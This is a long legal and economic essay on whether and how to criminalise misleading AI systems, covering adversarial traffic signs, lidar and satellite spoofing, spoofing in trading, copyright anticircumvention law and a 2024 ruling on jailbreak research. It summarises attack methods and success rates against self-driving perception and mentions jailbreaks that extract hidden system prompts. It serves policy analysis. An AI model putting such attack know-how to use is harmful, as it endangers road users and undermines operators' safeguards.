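Many times a second, a self-driving car's sensors collect data, its software detects objects and works out where the car is, a planner chooses a path, and the controls follow it. A false reading can cause a wrong move even if every later step works properly. For example, if the camera software mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the car may not stop.

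A lidar times how long its laser pulses take to return. An attacker who fires his own pulses can make it register a nonexistent object or miss a real one. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, describes how a missed object can lead to a collision. The lidar software fails to detect the object, the car's combined picture of the road leaves it out, and the planner chooses a path through it. This depends on the car giving its lidar more weight than its other sensors and on the attacker keeping up the false signal.

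False lidar readings can also make a car miscalculate its own position. In real-world experiments, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) produced errors of at least 4.2 metres in three popular positioning programs, more than the width of a typical lane.

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 30 metres in a tenth of a microsecond, so a transmitter that imitates the signals with timing errors that small can move the calculated position to another street.

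### What works on real cars

In 2018 researchers developed RP2, an attack on sign recognition that can hide a stop sign from a detector. They reported that it worked 63.5% of the time on the kind of model they had designed it for and 18.9% of the time on an unfamiliar one. They didn't try it on a commercial system.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt RP2 and two later attacks and tried to use them to hide signs from four recent production cars. They tested each combination of car, sign and attack three times, driving at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. It worked every time in the other two, both against the same car's stop sign detection, and one of those used a version of RP2. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared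 with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

Part of the explanation may be that cars keep signs in memory. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after detecting it for one second, and dropped it only after driving past it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to be detected only once. Suppose a car gets five chances to detect a sign, and an attack has an independent 50% chance of working each time. The attack would hide a real sign about 3% of the time, but a fake sign would register at least once about 97% of the time.

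A newer test of fake signs did have a high success rate. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers drove production cars from leading brands past images designed to make the cars register a particular sign. They made ten passes for each arrangement on a sunny afternoon and cleared the car's memory between passes. The car displayed the false sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning of children crossing, in 97% of the passes.

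Both tests recorded what the car displayed, not how it drove. A human driver would probably ignore a 5 km/h limit on a main road, and a driverless taxi may have a map of the real signs. The tests show that people can fool the sign readers in cars on sale, but they provide little evidence of how often this would cause a crash.

A low success rate is also less reassuring on a public road than in a car park. If a pattern misleads one car in 20 and 100 cars drive past it, the chance that it misleads at least one is over 99%.

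### Waiting for a crash or listing the tricks

Under a harm rule, Dana doesn't commit a crime by altering the sign for her film until a car hits something. If police find her filming at the junction, they can remove the pattern, but they can't charge her under the rule, even with an attempt, because she doesn't want a crash.

Even after a crash, the prosecutor has to prove each step from the false reading to the collision. A sticker may still be on the sign when investigators arrive, but a laser beam or radio signal may leave no physical trace. Its effect in the car's log could also look like an ordinary fault.

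A legislature that wants to act earlier could ban particular devices, such as lasers aimed at cars or transmitters that imitate satellites, but attackers can find other methods. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers used flat mirrors to redirect a lidar's own beams, which made objects appear in the car's picture of the road or disappear from it. They confirmed the optical effect in controlled real-world experiments and simulated its effect on a car's driving. The mirrors need no electronics and send no signal, so a ban on lasers and transmitters would not cover them. A ban on roadside mirrors would, but it would also prohibit the mirrors homeowners use to see round blind bends.

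Britain's Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018 makes it an offence to shine a laser at a vehicle if this dazzles or distracts the person controlling it, or is likely to. Concern about lasers aimed at aircraft prompted the Act, but it also covers trains, ships and cars. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, points out that the Act doesn't cover a laser aimed at a driverless car, because no person is controlling the car.

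### Laws that punish the danger

Aviation law has long had an offence that depends on danger and does not specify a device. Between 1949 and 1970, bombs destroyed 22 aircraft and killed more than 400 people, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. Governments responded with the Montreal Convention of 1971, which mostly concerns violence and explosives but also covers false information. The United States has a similar clause in section 32 of its federal criminal code.

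For roads in England and Wales, the main offence is section 22A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*. Germany's equivalent is section 315b of its criminal code. *Interference with Road Traffic*, a guide for learner drivers, describes that section as covering acts that create a specific danger to life, limb or property. Article 237 of Switzerland's criminal code covers roads, water and air in a single offence, and Lawbrary's *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) gives the text in English.

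| Law | Act | Mental state | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Convention, article 1(1)(e) | "communicates information" | Acts intentionally and "knows" the information is false | "thereby endangering the safety of an aircraft in flight" |
| US section 32 | Communicates information that "may reasonably be believed" | Acts wilfully, knowing the information is false | Endangers an aircraft in flight |
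| UK section 22A | Puts anything on or over a road, or "interferes" with a vehicle or traffic equipment | Acts "intentionally and without lawful authority or reasonable cause" | "obvious to a reasonable person that to do so would be dangerous" |
| German section 315b | Damages or removes vehicles or installations, creates obstacles, or makes "a similar, equally dangerous intervention" | Intention, with lower penalties for negligence | Endangers another person's life, health or valuable property |
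| Swiss article 237 | "obstructs, disrupts or endangers public traffic" | Acts "wilfully" and causes the danger "knowingly" | "danger to the life and limb of other people" |

Suppose Tomas, a delivery driver, doesn't want his employer to know he goes home for lunch. He buys a transmitter that feeds his van's tracker a false position. He lives near an airport, and the receiver on a landing aircraft picks up the signal too.

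Tomas has communicated information he knows to be false. It is less clear whether the Montreal Convention also requires him to have known about the aircraft. If it does, he is not guilty, but if it doesn't, he has committed an offence that carries "severe penalties" under the treaty, although he was only trying to fool his boss. The American clause is also hard to apply, because a receiver doesn't believe anything. A prosecutor could argue that the pilots believed their display, but not if the aircraft had no pilot.

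Another clause of the Centre for International Law's *1971 Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (1971), an unofficial text of the treaty, covers interference with the operation of air navigation facilities if it is likely to endanger aircraft. Tomas could argue that the satellites kept working normally. The Beijing Convention of 2010, a successor treaty, deals with that argument by counting signals and data as navigation facilities.

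Section 22A requires much less awareness. The offender must intend to interfere, but need not realise that this is dangerous, as long as a reasonable person would. The court also takes account of what the accused knew. Most people would see no danger in a small sticker that leaves a stop sign readable, so a teenager who puts one there to advertise his band is probably not guilty. The founder is guilty even if other people wouldn't have known of the danger, because his engineer has told him what an altered sign does to the competitor's cars.

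What counts as obvious will change as driverless cars become common and people learn what confuses them. That makes the offence less predictable than a list of banned devices, but Parliament doesn't have to amend it whenever someone finds a new technique. The offence also doesn't cover honest testing, since Wang and colleagues endangered nobody on their empty roof, and an engineer who works on a closed road with permission has lawful authority.

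Section 22A may still have a gap. Someone who puts up a misleading poster in his own front garden places nothing on or over the road and doesn't touch a road sign, so a prosecutor would have to argue that he interfered with the cars. The section covers interfering with traffic equipment "directly or indirectly", but those words don't apply to vehicles, so a defence lawyer could argue that interfering with a car indirectly isn't an offence. The third category in the German law, a similar and equally dangerous intervention, seems to fit the poster better.

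Section 22A requires only that an act would be dangerous, so Karl is guilty under it even if a road worker removes his pattern before any car arrives. German courts generally require a near-accident, in which only luck prevented the harm. If the car at Karl's junction detected the van early and stopped smoothly, he has not committed the completed offence under German law, but he could still be guilty of an attempt because he knew that somebody might die and went ahead. The normal German maximum is five years in prison, but someone who meant to cause an accident faces between one and ten years.

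The Swiss offence would be the hardest of the three road offences to prove against a careless prankster, because it requires him to know that he is endangering people. It would still cover the film-makers, who understood the risk.

### What Britain decided about automated vehicles

The Law Commissions reviewed these offences before many driverless cars were on British roads and concluded that most conceivable interference was already criminal. In their view, section 22A covers defacing a sign, blocking a sensor and using a laser to confuse a lidar, provided the danger is obvious.

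The Commissions also considered an older offence, tampering with a vehicle's brakes or "other part of its mechanism", which applies even when there is no danger. Most respondents to their consultation saw merit in extending it to the signs, beacons and networks that automated vehicles rely on. The Commissions decided against this because section 22A and criminal damage law already covered serious cases, and the extension would have added only minor ones, such as splashing mud on a road sign. If the mud created an obvious danger, section 22A would apply.

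They did recommend extending the tampering offence to sensors and software on the vehicle itself, and section 55 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* mostly does so. It covers equipment in or on a vehicle that is designed to let or help something other than a person inside control its movement, and any software or data in that equipment. The section doesn't mention sensors, but a lidar would probably qualify. It came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. The extended offence is a rule about technique, but it is fairly harmless because few people have a good reason to tamper with a stranger's car, and the law exempts those who do.

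The Commissions' other main proposal was a more serious offence for interference that causes death or serious injury. Prosecutors could already charge manslaughter, but lawyers disagreed about how it applied. In 2012 the Court of Appeal upheld a manslaughter conviction based on a breach of section 22A. Critics objected that section 22A is essentially a crime of negligence, and that negligence shouldn't be enough for that kind of manslaughter. The Commissions preferred a specific offence with clear elements, and 91% of those who responded on this point agreed.

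They proposed that the offender need only intend to interfere with the vehicle, the road or the traffic equipment. He would not have to foresee the danger, let alone the death. Alexander and Ferzan would reject this, because they think nobody deserves punishment for a risk he didn't notice.

The Commissions heard the argument about luck when they proposed a similar offence for companies that withhold safety information. Five AI, a developer of self-driving technology, thought the penalty should reflect the risk rather than a single unlucky result. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, agreed that punishing more heavily because of a bad outcome was irrational, but called this irrationality "part of our natural human moral compass". The Commissions kept the heavier offence, partly so that the death would be central to the trial rather than just a factor in sentencing.

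Parliament adopted the offence for interference in section 54 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which adds a section 22B to the older Act. It had not come into force by May 2026. The prosecution must prove three things:

- The defendant committed the section 22A offence.
- This caused an authorised automated vehicle to commit a traffic infraction.
- The infraction caused someone's death or serious injury.

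The maximum sentence is fourteen years, compared with seven for section 22A alone under the *Road Traffic Act 1991*. Both film-makers would be guilty of the basic offence as soon as they put up their patterns, but only Dana could also be guilty under section 22B. This takes the resulting harm into account without requiring it for punishment.

The second requirement could exclude some fatal cases. A car that runs a stop sign has clearly committed an infraction. But suppose somebody uses a mirror to make a car detect a child who isn't there. The car brakes hard, and the motorcyclist behind hits it and dies. A human driver who braked for what looked like a child would probably have done nothing wrong, so a court might find that the car had committed no infraction. The person with the mirror would then face only the basic offence or a manslaughter charge.

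The new offence also doesn't apply if the misled car is an ordinary one whose driver relied on its sign display, even though a resulting death would be just as serious. One consultee thought it unfair to treat tampering with automated vehicles differently, and the Commissions urged the government to consider covering conventional vehicles too. Parliament didn't extend the offence to them.

### Cotton in an air sampler

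Some sensors don't steer anything. In 2016 an air quality station in Xi'an, China, moved to the roof of a university building. Sixth Tone reported at the time that the station's manager, surnamed Li, kept a key. He and several others blocked the station's sampling equipment with cotton to make the air look cleaner. The station sent hourly readings to a national centre, which published them online.

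The false readings diverged from those at nearby stations. Over three hours on the evening of 5 March, the station's figure for coarse particles fell by 41%, from 361 to 213, while the average at nearby stations rose by 14%. If the station's figure had also risen by 14%, it would have been about 410, nearly twice the published figure.

In 2017 a court in Xi'an convicted five people of disrupting a computer information system and sentenced them to between 15 and 22 months in prison. One of them had only known about the cotton and asked Li to lower the pollution figures. China's Supreme People's Court later made the decision a guiding case, which lower courts are supposed to consult. InforMEA's *Guiding Case No. 104*, a summary on a UN-backed website about environmental law, explains that the court treated the sampler as part of the computer system. The cotton restricted the airflow and distorted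 the data, which the court regarded as a malfunction.

An American court could find it difficult to call this a computer crime, because nobody had altered the station's program, which correctly processed the air that reached it. The Xi'an court could rely on an official legal interpretation that interfering with environmental sampling and severely distorting the data counts as disrupting a computer system. The case is therefore weaker support for treating a doctored stop sign as computer crime than it first appears. The cotton was also inside the equipment, whereas a sign is outside the car. A closer comparison would be spraying water around the station to wash the dust out of the air. The sampler would work perfectly, but its readings would no longer represent the district.

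The offence required "severe consequences", so the court had to explain what harm the cotton had done. It relied on the repeated interference, the size of the distortion and the fact that the public had already seen the figures, but didn't identify anyone who had fallen ill. The environment ministry had also used the figures to rank 74 cities. In the court's view, this damaged the government's credibility and misinformed its decisions.

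Some of this is real harm. A person with asthma might have gone for a run that evening because the published figure was 213 instead of 410. Other cities may have ranked lower than they deserved. And once people learn that officials have falsified one station's readings, they have reason to doubt the rest. But a prosecutor would struggle to find such a runner, or to prove that she checked that station's reading and would otherwise have stayed home.

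Of the model rules, only the technique rule clearly covers the case. Nobody proved a loss or injury that would satisfy the harm rule, and a few days of false readings may not have created a serious enough risk for the danger rule. Li and the others apparently wanted to make their district look good, which is not one of the aims the purpose rule lists.

Forgery may be a better model than endangerment or computer crime. Section 268 of the German criminal code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English version, punishes forging a "technical record", meaning data that a device produces automatically and that is meant to prove a legally relevant fact. Influencing the result by interfering with the recording process counts as producing a counterfeit. The offender must be trying to deceive someone in legal dealings, but the offence does not require that anyone is hurt or deceived.

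That would describe the wrong in Xi'an more accurately, if the readings counted as proof of something legally important. It would also exclude trivial cases. An office worker who holds a warm mug against the thermostat to turn on the air conditioning also corrupts a measurement, but nobody needs the thermostat's reading as proof of anything.

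## Which kind of rule prevents more harm, and what does it cost honest people?

An offence does the most good when it deters people from doing something dangerous. Whether it does depends partly on how someone like Dana sees the threat of punishment when she is deciding whether to paste a pattern on a stop sign for her film. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compares *act-based* sanctions, which follow a forbidden act whether or not it does any harm, with *harm-based* sanctions, which follow only if it does. The technique, danger and purpose rules are all act-based.

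### The fine that would stop Dana

*Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Shavell, 2003) mostly assumes that people do something if they gain more from it than they expect to lose. Suppose the film is worth $500 to Dana (b), and an altered sign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash (p). The police catch 5% of the people who alter signs (q_a), but half of those whose signs cause a crash (q_h), because a crash brings investigators to the junction.

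- If the law punishes the act, Dana expects to lose q_a times the fine. To deter her, the fine has to be above b/q_a = $500/0.05 = $10,000.
- If the law punishes only the harm, she pays only if the sign causes a crash and the police then catch her. The fine has to be above b/(p × q_h) = $500/(0.001 × 0.5) = $1,000,000.

The two fines would deter her equally if she could pay either. But suppose she has only $20,000. She can pay the smaller fine, so it still deters her. Under the harm rule she can't lose more than $20,000, and a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing that is an expected loss of $10, which won't stop her from making a $500 film.

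A court could send her to prison instead. Shavell treats prison as a second choice because it uses resources, whereas a fine only transfers money. He also points out that cautious people fear a rare, heavy penalty more than a common, light one, even when the average penalty is the same, which counts in favour of the harm rule. Still, someone who doctors a stop sign for a film is probably not very cautious, and may never seriously consider the risk of a crash.

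A harm rule deters people who aim at harm much better than people who merely risk it. If Dana could earn her $500 only by filming a crash, the low chance of one would reduce her expected gain and her expected fine in the same proportion. The p then cancels out, and a fine just above $500/0.5 = $1,000 is enough to deter her. Shavell draws the same distinction between someone who throws a rock to break a window and a firm that saves money by dumping waste in a river whether or not the waste hurts anyone.

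Garoupa and Obidzinski's *The Scope of Punishment* finds, in the simplest version of its model, that act-based sanctions deter just as well as harm-based ones but punish more people. If 100,000 people altered signs despite the fines threatened in Dana's example, the act rule would fine 5,000 of them $10,000 each, and the harm rule would fine 50 of them $1,000,000 each. The total is $50 million either way. Economics doesn't settle whether 5,000 moderate fines are fairer than 50 ruinous ones. That is partly the old dispute over whether punishment should depend on luck.

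### When a ban costs more than it saves

The state should not ban an act just because a ban would deter it. If an average crash does $2 million of harm, the expected harm from Dana's sign is $2,000, all for a $500 film, so stopping her is clearly worthwhile.

Now suppose 1,000 people try strange prompts on a chatbot, to test it or to get help it wrongly refuses. Each gets $500 of value from this and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the same $2 million of harm, so the expected harm is $20 a person. A ban that everyone obeyed would prevent $20,000 of expected harm but cost the users $500,000, and nearly all of that cost would fall on people who would never have harmed anyone.

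Shavell's model addresses this by setting the sanction according to the expected harm. If the authorities caught 5% of users and fined them $400 each, the expected fine would be $20 per user, and those with $500 at stake would carry on. This works for penalties like parking charges, but a criminal conviction can also lead to the loss of a job or a visa, so a legislature can't easily keep the expected penalty to the equivalent of $20.

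The authorities would also have to know that the chance of harm is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. A court that applies a harm rule only needs to know what harm occurred. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, therefore argues that the law should tend to intervene later when the state knows less about a danger than the people who create it. If officials can't tell how likely someone is to step on an exposed live wire, they will struggle to set the right penalty for leaving it there. If they know that an insecticide causes cancer and its users don't, they should intervene early, or at least warn people.

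In Shavell's account, safety regulators limit themselves to things they can judge with some confidence. They require hotels to have sprinklers, but they don't usually regulate how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. A ban on altering road signs is like the sprinkler rule, since almost nobody has a good reason to alter one and an officer can see the result. A general ban on adversarial inputs is closer to regulating the wood, because officials would need to know what each input does to each system, and that changes with every update.

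Even a simple-looking ban can cover harmless acts if the legislature words it too broadly. Florida's number plate law, for example, led police to jail a man over a partly covered letter S. A harm rule avoids most such cases because it doesn't apply to acts that hurt nobody. Shavell guesses that courts would face at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to examine all careless behaviour, instead of only the careless behaviour that leads to an accident.

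### Traders who misled other traders' algorithms

In 2010 Congress banned a form of market manipulation without requiring proof of a result. The ban covers *spoofing*, which means placing an order to buy or sell while intending to cancel it before anyone can complete the trade. To prove completed manipulation, the authorities traditionally had to show that a trader had created an *artificial price*, one that ordinary supply and demand would not have produced. To prove an attempt, they had to show that the trader meant to create one. Britain had made a similar change to fraud law in 2006, when it stopped requiring proof that anyone had been deceived.

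Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, explains the trick with an example from corn trading. The price is $3.05 a bushel, and a trader wants to buy at $3.00. He places a small order to buy at that price, then large orders to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on. The large orders make it look as if many people want to sell, so the price drops and somebody sells to him at $3.00. He cancels the large orders within milliseconds. Then he does the same in reverse to sell at a higher price.

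In 2011, Michael Coscia had a program written to place large orders that he intended to cancel. In about ten weeks it placed more than 450,000 of them and made him $1.4 million. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy", which the programmer took to mean getting a reaction from other algorithms. So the case was largely about using one program to mislead others, even though each order was a valid input.

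A rule requiring proof of an artificial price would have been very awkward to apply here. One cycle of buying and selling copper futures took about two-thirds of a second and moved the price slightly. One firm lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and another lost $10,000 in an hour. Prosecutors would have had to show what the price would otherwise have been in each of those fractions of a second. Ripple notes that a spoofing conviction does not require proof of manipulation.

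Coscia was hard to distinguish from honest traders because high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* mentions traders' complaints that the ban could cover many legitimate strategies. The court answered that an honest trader is willing to complete his order under some conditions, whereas a spoofer never wants to complete it.

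The exchange's records made that intention unusually easy to prove. On the Chicago exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. His program cancelled the large orders when a short time had passed, a small order had been filled, or anyone began to fill a large one. The jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The losses still affected his punishment, because the judge used an estimate of them to increase the sentence.

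Prosecutions did become more common. In 2010 Bart Chilton, then a member of the commission that regulates these markets, complained that it had successfully prosecuted only one manipulation case in 35 years, although it had settled others. Cleary Gottlieb (2017) describes Coscia as the first trader convicted under the new ban. Herrick's *First Appellate Decision Involving Federal Anti-Spoofing Provision Sends Clear Message* (2017) reviews the three spoofing prosecutions the Justice Department had brought by August 2017. In 2020 JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $920 million to settle an investigation mainly about spoofing.

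These figures suggest that the ban made cases easier to bring, though better trading records and greater interest from prosecutors probably helped. They don't measure how much spoofing the ban prevented or how many lawful orders it deterred.

The ban also has advantages that a general law on misleading AI would lack. It covers only trading under the rules of registered exchanges, which professionals choose to join and which log every order. Few traders have a good reason to place an order they are determined to cancel. Read literally, though, the statute might cover someone who places and withdraws an order just to test his connection. It requires an intent to cancel the order, but not an intent to cause anyone a loss.

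### Locks on garage doors and video games

Copyright law has a much broader technique rule. Section 1201 of the US copyright code, which Congress passed in 1998, prohibits bypassing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and selling tools designed mainly for that purpose. Copyright owners can sue, and breaking the rule wilfully for profit is a crime. Congress was mostly worried about people copying films and music, but nearly every modern device contains copyrighted software.

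Companies soon used the section against competitors. *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* (Jeweler, 2004) describes how the printer maker Lexmark sued Static Control, which made a chip that let other companies' toner cartridges work in Lexmark's printers. In 2003 a court ordered Static Control to stop selling the chip. An appeal court lifted the order the following year, after Static Control had lost many months of sales. The court said, among other reasons, that Lexmark's lock didn't control access to the printer's program, because anyone who bought the printer could read the program straight from its memory.

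Chamberlain, which made garage door openers, sued Skylink for selling a remote control that worked with them. Chamberlain's remotes constantly changed their signal for security, and Skylink's remote bypassed that system. A homeowner who bought one wanted to open her own garage, not to copy software. The Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink in *The Chamberlain Group v. Skylink Techs* (2004) because its remote enabled only uses that copyright law allows. The court held that section 1201 covers only access that is reasonably related to the rights copyright protects. It feared that a broader reading would make a burglar who disabled an alarm in a house full of books guilty of breaking copyright law.

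Six years later, in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit rejected that limit. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* for its users. The game's maker, Blizzard, introduced software called Warden to detect and disconnect such programs, and MDY changed Glider to avoid detection. The court held that players who used Glider broke their contract but did not infringe copyright. It still held MDY liable under section 1201 for helping players get past Warden into the live game.

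The judges thought the text left them no choice, because the part of section 1201 on access doesn't mention infringement. They may well be right, but the result seems hard to reconcile with another part of the same judgment. There they refused to treat every breach of Blizzard's terms as infringement, because a software company could then make any conduct it disliked an infringement. Under their reading of section 1201, a company can come close to that by enforcing its terms with a technical lock.

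Chamberlain's approach keeps the technique as one element of the wrong but also requires a link to the interest the law is meant to protect. A law on misleading AI could do the same, for example by prohibiting people from getting past a face check only where the check guards money, private data or a restricted place. Companies would then have less reason to use the law against a rival's toner cartridges.

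### A refusal that researchers welcomed

The Ninth Circuit was not very worried about harmless users, partly because the Library of Congress can exempt them. The Library considers requests every three years. In 2024 it considered an exemption for "trustworthiness research", the supporters' term for testing generative AI for bias, discrimination and other harmful output.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The main reason was that section 1201 probably doesn't cover what the researchers do. The Office considered three kinds of barrier:

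- **Accounts.** Researchers whose accounts a company has closed sometimes open new ones. They still enter a valid password, and most trial courts have held that using a valid password isn't circumvention even if the user had no permission.
- **Rate limits.** Companies limit how many prompts a user can send in a given time. Researchers who slow their programs down are complying with the limit, and OpenAI's own instructions explain how to do it.
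- **Safeguards.** Filters and safety training don't ask for a key or a code, and an almost endless variety of prompts gets through them. A jailbreak goes through the same process as any other prompt.

The Copyright Office worried that an exemption could do harm by implying that everyone it didn't cover was breaking the law. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official, Suzy Wilson, as saying the decision was not a judgment on the policy behind the research.

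Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), disagreed on one point. It considered that a researcher who uses a jailbreak to extract a system prompt the model was trained not to reveal does circumvent a protective measure. This claim is narrower than Kilovaty's about hacking because it concerns a particular hidden text, not everything the model might write.

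The Office's reasoning could weaken Microsoft's section 1201 claim in its lawsuit over bypassed content filters. If a filter isn't an access control and a working key isn't a circumvention tool, that claim would mostly fail, though the hacking claim over stolen keys would be unaffected. But courts don't have to follow the Office, and it was considering researchers' prompts, not a filter that only approved customers may switch off.

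In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomes the Office's reasoning but regrets that it didn't grant an exemption. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its faults.) A researcher who decrypts a protected model to look for bias could still be liable under section 1201, and the decision doesn't protect anyone from liability under the anti-hacking Act.

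### Has the law really stopped researchers?

Supporters of the exemption argued that fear of section 1201 has a "chilling effect". The Copyright Office looked for examples and found none convincing. A paper that supporters cited gave three examples: security researchers had asked for an exemption, AI researchers had asked for one too, and OpenAI had accused the *New York Times* of hacking. The requests for exemptions show that researchers were worried, but not that they had abandoned any projects.

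There is evidence that companies have hindered people testing their AI systems, and they did not need a statute to do it. In one study of jailbreaks, researchers left Ernie, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main experiments, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly banned an artist who was testing whether it would reproduce film stills. He opened new accounts and finished the work, but lost his subscription fees.

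The Office also pointed to many studies that tested jailbreaks on commercial chatbots without any trouble. These studies are weaker evidence that the law deters few researchers than they seem. Researchers who give up on a lawyer's advice don't publish papers about it, so the lack of such papers doesn't show how many people the law deters.

In 2016 a working group convened by the NTIA published a survey of security researchers. In it, 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw, but 92% said they generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure. The survey is better evidence that researchers worry about the law than that they stop working because of it, since the respondents chose to answer and the questions were about ordinary software rather than AI systems.

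In other cases the law did stop someone, at least for a while. In 2000 a music industry group invited the public to try to remove its digital watermarks. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues succeeded and planned to present their methods in April 2001. The group warned them that they might face legal action under the 1998 copyright law, so they withdrew the paper and didn't present it until that August. In the Boston subway dispute, a judge's temporary order kept the students from giving their talk, although the order lapsed ten days later.

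In both cases, the owner of the flawed system made the threat, which delayed publication of the flaw. Legislators should probably treat such delays as the best-documented harm from a broad rule, and be more skeptical of estimates of how much research never began. The harm from lost research could still be large. If one abandoned test would have revealed a pattern that makes a car ignore stop signs, the public loses much more than the researcher does.

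### Promises, policies and defences

The easiest remedy is for prosecutors to promise restraint. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it doesn't qualify.

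A defendant can't rely on the policy in court, and the next Attorney General can withdraw it. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue under the same Act. It also depends on what counts as "security". A researcher who gets a hiring model to reject women has found a serious fault, but perhaps not a security flaw. The NTIA suggested that biased or discriminatory output might count as one and asked the Copyright Office to read its existing exemption for security research that way, but the Office declined.

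A company can offer a *safe harbour*, a public promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules. This protects them from lawsuits by the party most likely to object. But according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, companies' disclosure policies generally leave out faults unrelated to security. A promise not to sue also doesn't stop a company from closing accounts, so the researchers who proposed safe harbours for AI wanted protection against that too. And because the company writes the rules, it can exclude the tests that would embarrass it most.

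A statutory defence is more dependable. In December 2025 Portugal changed its cybercrime law so that certain unauthorised access is not punishable if its only purpose is to find vulnerabilities and improve security. Researchers must not seek any profit beyond their normal pay, must report the flaw promptly to the system's owner and the authorities, and must delete the data they obtained within ten days of the repair. The law also rules out some methods, such as phishing and overloading a server. The same month Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence to the Computer Misuse Act.

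Portugal's approach suits a researcher who finds one flaw in one company's server. It suits adversarial inputs less well, because the same pattern may mislead cars from many manufacturers, and there may be no quick fix. A researcher who found such a pattern might have to report it to a dozen companies and then wait years. A legislature could let her publish the finding after a fixed period, but without a print-ready file of the pattern.

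All these remedies start with a broad ban and then exempt a group that lawmakers happen to trust. The exemptions would protect Felten and an engineer who has a bank's permission to test its lending model, but not the woman who wears makeup because she dislikes cameras, since she has no flaw to report and no wish to help the operator.

### Leaving it to the people who build the machine

Shavell suggests fencing a reservoir when polluters are hard to catch. The AI equivalent is to require makers and operators to build systems that are harder to mislead.

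Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, takes this approach for systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many that score people's credit, sort job applications or identify faces at a distance. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses and change their output. Where appropriate, makers must include measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. A maker that falls short can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

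The sums look much better for a carmaker than they did for Dana. Suppose the company could save $5 million by leaving out a check that compares the camera's reading of a sign with a map, and an inspector would notice this 80% of the time. A fine above $6.25 million ($5 million/0.8) would make the expected fine larger than the saving. The company can afford that, and the inspector only has to visit a few factories rather than watch every junction. The carmaker also usually knows more about the system's weaknesses than the police, the courts or the person with the sticker.

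In Europe, that example would need a different law, because cars have their own safety rules and most of the AI Act, including article 15, doesn't apply to them directly. Article 15 also doesn't cover every chatbot or shopping assistant. It applies only to high-risk systems, and Marta's assistant probably isn't one, even though it can spend her money.

Compliance with a duty on makers can also be hard to check. An inspector can see whether a car compares its camera images with a map, but can't so easily tell whether a neural network is robust enough. Training a network on misleading examples reduces its errors but doesn't eliminate them, so a rule demanding zero errors would ban the technology. Requiring "appropriate" robustness leaves room for engineers to improve, but gives makers little idea in advance of what will satisfy a court.

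A law against attackers is still needed when makers have a duty to secure their systems, just as burglary is still a crime where building codes require decent locks. But the law can protect only those who take precautions. Germany's offence of data espionage, for example, covers only data that somebody has specially secured against unauthorised access. A law against misleading AI systems could require the same of operators, at least when only money is at stake. That condition would be wrong when someone misleads a self-driving car at a road junction, because the person who gets hurt had no say in how the car was built.

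Making AI systems harder to fool does not benefit everyone, either. Most people gain if a car reads signs correctly or a bank spots a forged payslip. But a duty to resist misleading inputs also pushes the makers of face recognition to identify people who are trying to hide. If police cameras get much better at recognising covered faces, Leila could lose her anonymity at the protest even if no law bans her scarf.

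## Can intent separate resistance from sabotage?

Leila covers her face at the protest so that software can't identify her. The man beside her, who plans to throw a bottle, covers his for the same reason. Like the dissident and the fugitive in printed glasses, they both intend to defeat the system, so an offence that requires only that intention can't separate them. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) point out in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that a person in a mask may be a protester or a bank robber, so the software can't tell them apart either.

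If the rule required an ulterior intent, such as hiding one's face in order to injure somebody, only he would be guilty. This distinguishes him from Leila because she only wants to escape the system. But other protesters want to damage a system, or are at least willing to.

### What would count as failure?

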